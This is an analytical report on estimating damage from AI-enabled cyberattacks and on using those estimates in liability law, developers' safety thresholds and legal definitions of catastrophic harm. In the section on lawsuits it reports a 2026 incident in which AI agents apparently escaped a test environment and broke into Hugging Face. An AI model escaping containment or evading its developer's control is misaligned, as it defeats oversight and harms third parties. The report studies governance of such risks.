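Input-output totals are the least useful estimates in court, because they consist largely of losses that courts rarely award. In KPMG's estimate for the rail attack, £1.28 billion of the £1.8 billion falls on builders, makers of building materials and supply chains, and most of that would be purely economic loss. In the reconstruction of the JLR estimate, nearly half of the £1.9 billion fell on other organisations. A government deciding whether to offer emergency support would still want these totals.

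Event studies suit claims by shareholders that a company misled them about its security. The loss they claim is the fall in the share price when the truth comes out, which is what an event study estimates. But each claim concerns a single firm, and only a very large fall, such as Equifax's, would stand out from the share price's usual movements.

Insurance claims can help legislators decide how much cover to require or where to cap liability, but the heavy tail of losses makes both choices difficult. For the firm with one incident every ten years, a median loss of £100,000 and σ = 2.5, the 1-in-100-year loss is £2.5 million. A policy that paid up to that amount per incident would cover only 22% of the expected damage. Raising the limit to the 1-in-1,000-year loss of £34 million would increase this to 58%. If liability were capped at either level, victims would bear the remaining damage.

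The type of cover matters as well as the amount. Gallagher found that nearly 88% of large British businesses had bought cyber insurance but only 59% were covered for third parties' legal claims. A law that required only "cyber insurance" could therefore leave victims with no insurance to pay their claims.

A government could use a survey to set the size of a levy on developers that pays into a compensation fund, even though the survey can't show that AI caused any one victim's loss. In the previous section, the survey-based estimate of AI's damage to British firms was £0.5 billion a year, assuming that AI's share was 20%. A fund could raise that sum and pay each victim 20% of its proven loss, without asking whether AI was involved. The United States already pays for vaccine injuries through a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The damage estimate ranged from £0.1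 billion to £2.2 billion, so the fund would have to adjust the levy as claims came in. A levy based on usage would also charge careful and careless developers at the same rate.

### Paying for harm that is too large to insure

The economic case for liability is that a developer that pays for the harm it causes will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. In the ransomware example, a safeguard that costs £50 million a year and prevents the £75 million of damage is worth having, but a developer that pays nothing has no financial reason to adopt it. Charging the developer the full £275 million would also be a mistake, because it might then withdraw a model worth £150 million a year to its other users to prevent £75 million of damage.

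Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants this liability to be strict, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI development with blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where the person responsible pays for injuries even after taking reasonable care.

Strict liability does not work for a harm larger than the developer and its insurers can pay. Suppose that a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a £10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is £100 million a year. If the developer and its insurers could pay at most £10 billion, their expected liability would be only £100,000 a year.

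To close this gap, Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages in the smaller cases that do reach court. In the example, a court would add £5 to every £1 of compensation so that the developer paid an average of £120 million a year. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, but Weil would not. By February 2026, his framework also included insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to an advertisement for one of his talks (Harvard College, 2026).

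One objection is that developers would work hard to prevent small incidents and do little about the catastrophe. Halving the ordinary harm alone would save the developer £60 million a year, although it is worth only £10 million to society. Halving the chance of the catastrophe alone is worth £50 million to society but would save the developer almost nothing. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that this could be a problem and proposes giving heavy weight to elasticity, meaning how much the uninsurable risk falls when the compensable harm falls.

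Suppose that halving the ordinary harm would cut the chance of catastrophe by 10%, which is worth another £10 million. The total benefit is then £20 million, and punitive damages of £1 for every £1 of compensation would give the developer the right incentive to prevent small incidents. But the developer would pay only £40 million a year against £120 million of expected harm, so the same formula would give it too little reason to withhold the model.

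The inputs are also very uncertain. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100,000, the original £5 becomes 50p, and a jury would have no record of past events to help it decide which probability is right. American courts would also be limited by US Supreme Court rulings that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and that a jury may not punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case.

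Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that liability deals directly with the core problem, which is that developers create risks for other people. His argument is strong for ordinary attacks, where damage occurs often enough to measure and a developer can afford to pay for it. For catastrophes, the opposing argument is stronger, because the punitive charge depends on a probability and an elasticity that none of the methods can estimate reliably.

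### The law in December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link if it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A third party's contribution to the damage, such as a hacker's, does not reduce the maker's liability.

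The directive covers far fewer kinds of damage than an economist would count. Individuals can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. Companies cannot claim, and the directive excludes property used only for work and data used for work. If malware exploited a defect in a product and wiped a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of recovering them. The boiler factory could not claim any of its £3.4 million, and a pensioner who lost her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice could not claim either.

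The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims for lost money therefore depend mostly on each country's own law.

In California, a law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. This matters most when an agent fails by itself. A developer can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame a criminal who misused its model. Another California law, SB 53, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but victims cannot use it to claim damages. A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would make developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the model.

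According to the National Law Review, developers in the United States may also defend themselves by invoking the constitutional right to free speech or Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from suits over what other people publish. In a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, the court was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

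The main test of liability so far involves a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, describes a suit filed in September by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which seeks an injunction, a court order that would bar OpenAI from such conduct. In November, four other nonprofits sued five AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, over this and other incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is also limited to court orders. The Unfair Competition Law does not let private plaintiffs claim damages.

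California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says the public should not have to pay to protect itself from unsafe experiments. That expense is a defence cost, but the state is not claiming it as damages. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) says the state wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. The penalty would depend on the number of violations, not on what the attack cost. If the court counted each of the roughly 700 agents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $3.5 million. If it instead counted each of the 80 or so incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents, the penalty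 would be about $400,000.

No victim of an AI-enabled cyberattack seems to have sued a developer for damages yet. Hugging Face could be the first, since California's computer crime law lets the owner of a hacked computer claim compensation, including the cost of checking whether the intruder altered anything. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, while OpenAI said the attack did not affect customer data or the service. Hugging Face's largest provable loss may therefore be the cost of responding to the attack, which it could document with invoices and staff records.

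## Using the estimates to set capability thresholds

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide whether it needs extra safeguards. Most leading developers have published safety frameworks that explain how they decide. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes the usual steps. The developer identifies the main risks, sets capability thresholds, tests its models against them, and adds safeguards when a model could otherwise enable serious harm. To set the thresholds, the developer first has to decide how much harm counts as serious.

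### How four developers define serious harm

The current definitions are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. OpenAI also wrote a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with new laws.

| Framework | Version | Harm | Dollar figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
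| OpenAI, Preparedness | 2, April 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands, or "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage" | Hundreds of billions |
| OpenAI, Governance | May 2026 | More than 50 deaths, or "$1 billion of property damages or losses arising from a single incident" | $1 billion |
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | The most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | None |
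| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | For cyberattacks, "additional expected harm at severe scale" | None |
| Meta | 2, April 2026 | For cyberattacks, "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" | None |

OpenAI's two sums differ by a factor of at least 200. OpenAI (2026) still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, so a model could cross the legal threshold while remaining far below the company's own. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that Anthropic's original 2023 policy also referred to hundreds of billions of dollars. The current policy includes no dollar figure and leaves legal definitions to separate documents. Its capability thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. xAI used $1 billion in its August 2025 framework.

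### Turning $10 billion into a test

A developer cannot test a model for $10 billion of damage. It has to work back from the sum to something that a test can show. Suppose it wants to add safeguards once a model would add $10 billion a year of expected damage from computer worms. Suppose also that a worm costs $20 billion on average, that there would be none without the model, and that each hacker who is able to make one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing it in a given year. Counting only the first worm in a year, expected damage reaches $10 billion when the chance of a worm reaches 50%. If n hackers are able to make one, that chance is

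1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

which equals 50% when n is about 6,900. If there are 30,000 moderately skilled hackers in the world, that is 23% of them. The developer could therefore run a trial and add safeguards if at least 23% of such hackers succeed with the model's help. In their worm study, Halstead and Righetti used a similar criterion, 25% of moderately skilled hackers, but they chose the percentage first and estimated the damage afterwards.

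The same calculation gives very different tests for other damage thresholds. For $1 billion, the required share of hackers is only 1.7%, and at that share a trial with 100 hackers would have an 18% chance of showing no successes. For $100 billion, no result would be enough, since a worm would cost only $20 billion even if it were certain to be released. The guess about hackers' willingness to release a worm matters just as much. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so, reaching the $10 billion threshold would take about 69,000 hackers, more than twice as many as there are.

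Such a trial is also expensive, because a hundred hackers working for three months amounts to 25 years of skilled labour. Developers therefore mostly rely on cheaper tests as proxies. OpenAI treats the results of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. It has also classified models as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they were.

### 20%, 2% and 0.2%

For cybercrime as a whole, Lukosiute and colleagues divide the extra damage by their baseline of $500 billion a year. An extra $100 billion is a 20% rise, $10 billion is 2% and $1 billion is 0.2%. Their 90% interval for the baseline runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and across that range an extra $100 billion is a rise of between 10% and 100%.

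| Added damage a year | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200 billion | 200% | 40% | 20% |
| $100 billion | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Depending on the baseline, $100 billion of added damage could mean that cybercrime damage doubles or grows by a tenth. The top row is included because "hundreds of billions" literally means at least $200 billion, so OpenAI's definition implies a rise of 40% or more on the central baseline.

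Lukosiute and colleagues think that AI could plausibly cause a 20% rise just by making existing attacks more efficient. But about $100 billion of the baseline is defence spending, which may not grow as fast as attacks. If it stayed the same, losses and response costs would have to rise by 25% to add $100 billion. If AI helped with only some crimes, the damage from those crimes would also have to rise by a larger percentage. If they made up a tenth of the baseline, it would have to triple.

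### Why a 20% rise would not show up in the data

Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the yearly figures are too uncertain to reveal AI's effect. The errors in these figures change from year to year. For example, if the share of victims who complain to the FBI went from 10% to 12%, reported losses would rise by 20% without any change in crime. The wide interval around the baseline would not be enough by itself to support the conclusion, because a method that was wrong by the same factor every year would still show a rise.

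Surveys have too few victims. If the standard deviation of losses is 23 times the mean, as for lognormal losses with σ = 2.5, a rise of r in the mean loss between two yearly surveys is statistically significant only if each survey has about

n = 2 × (1.96 × 23 ÷ r)²

victims. A 20% rise takes about 100,000 victims a year, while DSIT's mean cost comes from about 150. Only 6.9% of firms have a bad outcome, so DSIT would have to survey about 1.5 million firms, which is more than the number of UK firms with employees. A 2% rise would take 10 million victims.

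Lukosiute and colleagues therefore propose looking for signs of AI use instead:

- traces of AI-generated code in malware
- discussion of AI tools on criminal forums
- changes in how many people fraud operations employ
- regular tests of what AI models can do at each stage of typical attacks

A standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists would weigh this evidence for each type of crime and judge whether AI had raised the damage by, say, 20%.

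This seems better than waiting for the totals to change, but most of these signs show how many criminals use AI, and the panel also needs to know how much AI helps them. A 20% rise means that AI accounts for 20 ÷ 120, or 17%, of the new total. If attackers who use AI cause half of all losses, AI would have to raise the damage they do by 50% to reach that share. Malware samples and forum posts help to estimate the share of losses these attackers cause, but estimates of how much AI adds to their damage have to come from trials or expert judgement.

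The number of people working in fraud is especially hard to interpret. Lukosiute and colleagues cite UN estimates that criminals may be forcing about 220,000 people in Myanmar and Cambodia to run online scams. If AI replaces these workers, their number will fall while fraud stays the same or grows. If AI makes each worker more productive, the gangs may traffic more people.

### What the sum should count

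A developer that has settled on a sum must also decide which losses count toward it. If AI helped fraudsters take an extra $1,000 from each of 100 million people, it would add $100 billion of damage without any single catastrophe. This would not meet OpenAI's $1 billion definition, which requires a single incident. Meta requires a catastrophic outcome to be "instantaneous or irremediable", yet its list of outcomes includes large losses from scams, which build up over many separate frauds. These losses would qualify only if Meta considers stolen money impossible to recover. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes a similar condition at OpenAI, that the harm be immediate or irreversible.

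A loss of $100 billion in one week can overwhelm insurers and leave no rivals to take over the lost production. This justifies a lower threshold for single events, but it doesn't justify leaving out other losses.

The choice between expected and worst-case damage matters most for rare attacks. A model that adds a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion attack adds $1 billion of expected damage a year. Google DeepMind's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" could mean that the average added loss is severe, which is not true of this model, or that a severe loss has become more likely, which is true. A threshold based only on the worst case would apply to almost every capable model, because nobody can rule out a disaster, so the threshold also needs a minimum probability.

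Added damage also depends on what competitors offer. If five companies have equally good models, each could argue that its own adds no damage, because attackers would otherwise use another. Google DeepMind avoids this problem by comparing its model with a world without generative AI when it judges whether the model crosses a threshold, so all five would cross. It considers competitors' models later, when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic also allows arguments that consider only the risk its models add to the risk from other companies' models. If such an argument is important to a decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, have to approve the risk report. It seems right to estimate the total damage before considering competitors, because otherwise none of the five companies would add safeguards.

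AI also helps defenders. If a model enables $30 billion of extra damage and prevents $25 billion, the net damage of $5 billion is the relevant figure for deciding whether to release the model at all. The $30 billion is more useful for deciding on safeguards, because good safeguards could stop many attackers while leaving defenders most of their benefit. The net figure also doesn't show who loses. Lukosiute and colleagues expect large firms and rich countries to gain most from AI defences, while small firms, hospitals and poorer countries may fall behind.

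Finally, the developer has to choose the period over which to count damage. Halstead and Righetti argue for about 6 to 12 months. Models that anyone can download were about six months behind the best ones, and attackers can easily remove their safeguards. After about six months, a developer's safeguards on its own model prevent little, because attackers can use a downloaded one. Matching a model's performance also becomes 3 to 17 times cheaper after a year, so companies outside the rules can catch up. Each year, better algorithms reduce the computing power needed by a factor of 2 to 6, and a dollar buys 1.6 to 2.9 times as much computing power.

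The threshold depends heavily on the period over which damage is counted. A 20% rise in cybercrime adds $50 billion in damage over six months, so reaching $100 billion in that time takes a 40% rise. A short period also leaves out much of the benefit to defenders, which Halstead and Righetti expect mainly after 6 to 12 months. Their argument for a short period suits a company deciding what its own safeguards can achieve, but a government that wants to know what a new capability will cost society should count damage over a longer one.

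### Worms and blackouts as test cases

Each estimation method tends to produce its own kind of threshold.

| Method | Threshold it tends to produce |
| --- | --- |
| Victim survey | A percentage rise in the yearly damage from ordinary crime |
| Frequency-severity model | A yearly chance of a loss above a given size |
| Event study | A loss at one large company |
| Input-output model | A loss from a stoppage, including suppliers and customers |
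| Catastrophe scenario | A worst case, often $100 billion or more |

Whether worms meet a threshold depends on how it is defined. The extra damage from them is at most 2% of the baseline, so they would never meet a survey-based threshold of 20%. They would meet a threshold that required the chance of a $10 billion worm to double, because respondents thought the AI uplift would at least triple it. A threshold of $1 billion at one company could miss even NotPetya, since Merck's $670 million was the largest loss in Crosignani's study. Worms would meet a worst-case threshold of $100 billion, since Halstead and Righetti think a worm could do that much damage.

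For power cuts, most of the damage falls on the grid's customers, so the estimate depends on how the estimator treats indirect losses. In KPMG's train radio scenario, the outage costs about $2.3 billion by KPMG's calculation but as little as $0.2 billion in lost value added. It would cross a $1 billion threshold only under the higher estimate.

A week-long blackout affecting 100 million people would meet a worst-case threshold of $100 billion, but GovAI considers this scenario a poor reason to require costly safeguards against it. The main technical obstacle to a worm is the exploit, and a developer can test whether an AI can overcome it. A huge blackout has no single main obstacle to test for, because attackers would have to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. An AI that let less skilled groups do this would probably create worse dangers elsewhere. Leading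 states may already be able to do it, so it is unclear how better tools would affect the risk.

GovAI suggests that $10 billion may be a more useful threshold for grid attacks because attacks seem qualitatively easier at that scale. At $143 per person per day, $10 billion is the cost of about 10 million people losing power for a week. That is still roughly 1,000 times as disruptive as the worst grid attack so far, so the lower threshold would not apply to every model that can help someone break into a utility.

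### Triggers without a damage figure

Given these difficulties, a developer could define a threshold by what the model can do, without a dollar figure. OpenAI does this for its highest cyber tier. A model reaches that tier if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A developer can test for this before release, and the result does not depend on whether the baseline is $100 billion or $1 trillion, or on whether lost sales or supply-chain losses count.

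Meta instead starts from catastrophic outcomes, because it expects them to change less than the abilities of AI models. But Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* explains that the "high risk" threshold still depends on whether the model's capabilities could contribute substantially to a catastrophic scenario.

A capability trigger still depends on a damage estimate. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, defines capability thresholds as the points where capabilities would pose severe risk, so somebody has to decide what is severe. OpenAI's top tier specifies well-defended critical systems, presumably because breaking into them would do more damage than breaking into a poorly secured home computer. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to include an estimated impact in each of their attack scenarios. If a company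 keeps that estimate to itself, outsiders can't tell whether its trigger is too sensitive or not sensitive enough.

Anthropic's policy is an example of this problem. A $10 billion worm would fall far short of an existential threat, which may be why the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The company still restricted Claude Mythos to vetted defenders at first, so it considered some lesser level of cyber risk serious enough to act on, but that level is not in the policy. If Anthropic published a figure, even one as rough as "$10 billion, within a factor of three", others could judge whether the next model should be restricted in the same way.

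## Using the estimates to define catastrophic harm

Developers define severe AI harm in their own frameworks, but some laws also define it. A developer has to apply the legal definitions before release, to judge whether its model could cause such harm, and after an incident, to decide whether it must file a report. A damage estimate helps with either decision only if it includes the same losses as the legal definition being applied.

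| Text | Sum | Loss counted | Must it be one incident? | AI's part in the harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force | More than $1 billion | Damage to, or loss of, property | Yes | "Materially contribute" |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | More than $1 billion | The same | Yes | The same |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | At least $500 million | Damage of any kind | No, a series of cyberattacks counts | "Caused or materially enabled" |
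| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | None | Serious harm to property, among other harms | Yes, but of any size | "Directly or indirectly leads to" |
| EU Code of Practice, systemic risks | None | Not specified | No | Enabling the harm |

In California, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and only incidents in which the model does one of these things:

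- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of shares does not count. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists this exclusion among the changes that lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. The exclusion also avoids counting some losses twice, since a share price falls partly because the company has lost property. As a result, a share-price event study cannot directly show that an incident crossed the threshold.

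New York's legislature first passed a different definition, which Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". The final version, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's wording and drops the reference to rights in money. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

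SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, set a lower dollar threshold and counted more kinds of loss. ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* describes the bill's threshold for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as $500 million in damage from one attack or a series of them.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its effects and sets no monetary threshold. The definition, as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, covers incidents that lead to a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can choose to sign, adds a list of systemic risks to assess. *EU's General Purpose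 AI Code*, by Gilbert + Tobin, lists these as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and the manipulation of people.

### How much the AI has to do

Under the American laws, all the damage from an incident counts toward the threshold, whatever AI's share, as long as AI's contribution is material. An attack that caused $10 billion in damage could therefore qualify even if AI accounted for only 5% of it, or $500 million. Neither law gives a percentage for "material", so a court would have to decide whether 5% is enough.

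An early draft of SB 1047 covered harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", as quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener) SJUD Analysis*. SB 53 has a narrower test, which excludes information that people can find in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook with the same instructions, but not a competitor's chatbot. New York's law has the same exclusion and also lets a large developer argue that another person or factor was responsible.

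For cyberattacks, the requirement that the model act without meaningful human oversight may exclude more incidents than the $1 billion threshold does. Suppose hackers use an AI model to write an exploit, build a worm around it and release the worm themselves, causing $10 billion of damage. The model helped a great deal, but people directed the attack, so it probably falls outside the definition. The worm spreads without supervision, but it is not the AI model. The scenario in Halstead and Righetti's survey, in which AI helps lone hackers write elite exploits, may therefore not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure.

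### Three incidents against the definitions

Suppose, to isolate the money tests, that an AI agent had carried out each of these incidents by itself.

| Incident | All economic losses | Property damage, read narrowly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Jaguar Land Rover shutdown, 2025 | $1.4–3.3 billion | $0.3 billion at most |
| AI-related fraud in the United States, 2025 | $6.3 billion | $6.3 billion, at about $40,000 per victim |

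Halstead and Righetti infer that NotPetya infected about 664,000 computers. Replacing all of them at $500 each would have cost $330 million. But SB 53 also counts intangible property, which probably covers the data that NotPetya destroyed. The total passes $1 billion if each computer and its data were together worth more than about $1,500 on average. That seems likely for the computers of large companies, though nobody has published an estimate of the data's value.

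The JLR shutdown is harder to classify. JLR recorded £260 million (about $340 million) of response costs, and the rest of the damage was mostly lost profit, idle staff and losses at other firms. If lost output is not property damage, the shutdown falls well short of the threshold. A court might take a wider view, because California's Code of Civil Procedure defines an injury to property as "depriving its owner of the benefit of it", and JLR's owners lost the use of their factories for weeks. But SB 53 is worded differently, and no court seems to have ruled on its wording.

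Even if all economic losses counted, the choice of method could still determine whether the shutdown crossed the threshold. In the scenario with the fastest recovery and the most catching up, JLR's own loss was about £0.55 billion, or $0.7 billion. Adding suppliers and dealers brings the UK total to £1.1 billion, or $1.4 billion. Counting only JLR's loss would therefore put the shutdown below the threshold, while including knock-on losses would put it above.

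The $6.3 billion estimate for fraud comes from the Consumer Federation of America. The money that victims lost probably counts as property, and the list of crimes in SB 53 includes theft by false pretences. It is harder to establish that the losses came from a single incident, which would need 25,000 victims at $40,000 each to reach $1 billion. Neither American law defines "incident", so it is unclear whether an AI agent that ran the same scam on 25,000 people over six months would have caused one incident or 25,000. If it were 25,000, ordinary fraud could not qualify, however large the total loss.

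Lukosiute and colleagues call the focus on single events a possible blind spot. They point out that the EU Code's phrase "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" does not require one catastrophic event. The definition of a serious incident, by contrast, applies to each incident but has no minimum size, so one pensioner's loss of $40,000 might count as serious harm to property.

Another gap in SB 53 concerns the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A developer must report such a theft only if it causes death or injury, or if the resulting harm is catastrophic. If thieves used a stolen model to commit $900 million of fraud, the developer would apparently not have to report the theft or the fraud.

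### Who makes the estimate, and how quickly

Under SB 53, the developer decides whether an incident qualifies. It must report a qualifying incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents, so a victim could submit its own damage figures. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty for failing to report, and would presumably have to prove that the damage exceeded $1 billion.

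Fifteen days is very little time to estimate an incident's damage. JLR's factories were still shut 15 days after it announced the attack on it, and at £108 million a week it had lost about £230 million. If other firms had lost as much again, the total was about $0.6 billion, and whether it would pass $1 billion depended on a restart date that nobody knew. The Cyber Monitoring Centre published its estimate on day 50. A developer would find the damage harder to estimate than the Centre did, since it might not know who all the victims were.

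The developer could also argue that the 15 days had not started, because there is no critical safety incident to discover until the damage passes $1 billion. New York's law leaves less room for this argument. It gives the developer 72 hours, starting when it knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Suppose the developer's best estimate is $700 million, and the true figure has a 95% chance of being within a factor of 3 of that. If the error is lognormal, the chance that the damage exceeds $1 billion is about 26%. The law does not set a probability for a reasonable belief, but 26% is probably too low.

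In the EU, the reporting deadline depends on the kind of harm. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says that developers who sign the Code have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure if they know or reasonably suspect that their model caused it. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadline for serious harm to property is 15 days. These reports go to the EU's AI Office, while providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, report to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for reporting to national authorities.

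Developers have more time for the estimates they make before release. Large developers in California must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, and New York will require the same. Both laws let a developer set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so the $1 billion figure affects the decision to release only through the developer's calculation.

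### A fixed sum over time and across countries

Inflation lowers the real value of a fixed dollar threshold every year. Halstead and Righetti's inflation adjustment for NotPetya implies that prices rose by 36% between 2017 and 2026. If prices rise as much over the next nine years, $1 billion will buy what $730 million buys now, so smaller incidents will meet a $1 billion threshold for catastrophic harm.

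Neither law adjusts the sum automatically. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only those that determine which models and companies the law covers. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish yearly reports from 2028 that can recommend changes to any part of the law, including the sum.

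The same sum also represents very different harm in different countries. The Ukrainian finance minister's figure for NotPetya, about $560 million, was 0.5% of Ukraine's GDP and would fall below the threshold. The same share of US GDP would be about $146 billion. Halstead and Righetti note that, for individuals too, a given loss matters more to Ukrainians than to richer people. If losing 1% of one's income is equally bad at any income, a dollar lost in Ukraine in 2017 mattered as much as $17 lost in Germany, where GDP per person was 17 times as high. By that measure, Ukraine's $560 million loss was equivalent to a German loss of $9.5 billion.

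A threshold based on property damage makes this worse, because poor people own less property. An incident could cause $1 billion in damage by destroying 2,000 homes worth $500,000 each or 500,000 homes worth $2,000 each. An attack that stopped welfare payments for a month could leave millions of people without food and damage no property.

### Other ways to draw the line

A threshold set as a share of GDP adjusts for both inflation and national income. At 0.01%, it would be about $2.9 billion in the United States, £300 million in the UK and, using 2017 GDP, $11 million in Ukraine. In Tuvalu it would be about $6,000, so the law would also need a minimum threshold. An attack that spreads across 60 countries would also be hard to classify, because it could be catastrophic in one country and trivial in the others.

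Counting the people affected avoids the need to put a price on harm, and the American laws already use such counts for deaths and injuries. Officials can often count households without power within hours. But a count gives mild and severe harm the same weight. An online banking outage could affect 15 million people, but KPMG's highest estimate of the harm was only about £15 per person. A better measure would multiply the number of people by the days they go without an essential service, such as power or hospital care, though the law would have to list the services.

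A severity scale like the Cyber Monitoring Centre's has several thresholds instead of one, so duties can grow with the damage. All four totals in the reconstruction of the JLR estimate, from £1.1 billion to £2.5 billion, fall in Category 3, so a regulator would not have to decide which was right. Estimates near a boundary would still cause disputes. The NotPetya totals, from $2.6 billion to $17 billion, cover at least two categories.

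### The case for a number and the case for judgement

A fixed damage threshold treats every company alike and is harder to dispute after an incident. *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force and Final GPAI Code* (Latham & Watkins) notes that the EU Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, which gives developers some leeway. The Commission has drafted guidance on what counts as serious, but according to the law firm Freshfields, that guidance does not cover the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models. One company could therefore report an incident while another does not report an identical one. It is also hard to justify fining a company for misjudging a word like "serious".

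Judgement can be applied before anyone can estimate the damage in dollars, and it can cover harm to people and countries with little to lose in dollars. Regulators can also update guidance faster than legislators can amend a statute. The American definitions are less precise than they look because "property", "single incident" and "materially contribute" all need interpretation, and the interpretation of each can change the answer by more than any plausible error in the $1 billion figure.

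The EU's approach seems better for reporting incidents, at least when they affect infrastructure. A developer can find out within two days that a hospital or port has shut down, and an unnecessary report does little harm, especially since California and New York keep reports confidential. A monetary threshold is more useful for decisions before release, because the developer has months to make an estimate and needs something to compare it with. Legislators could make that threshold much clearer by specifying whether it includes lost output, suppliers' losses and the combined losses from many similar frauds.
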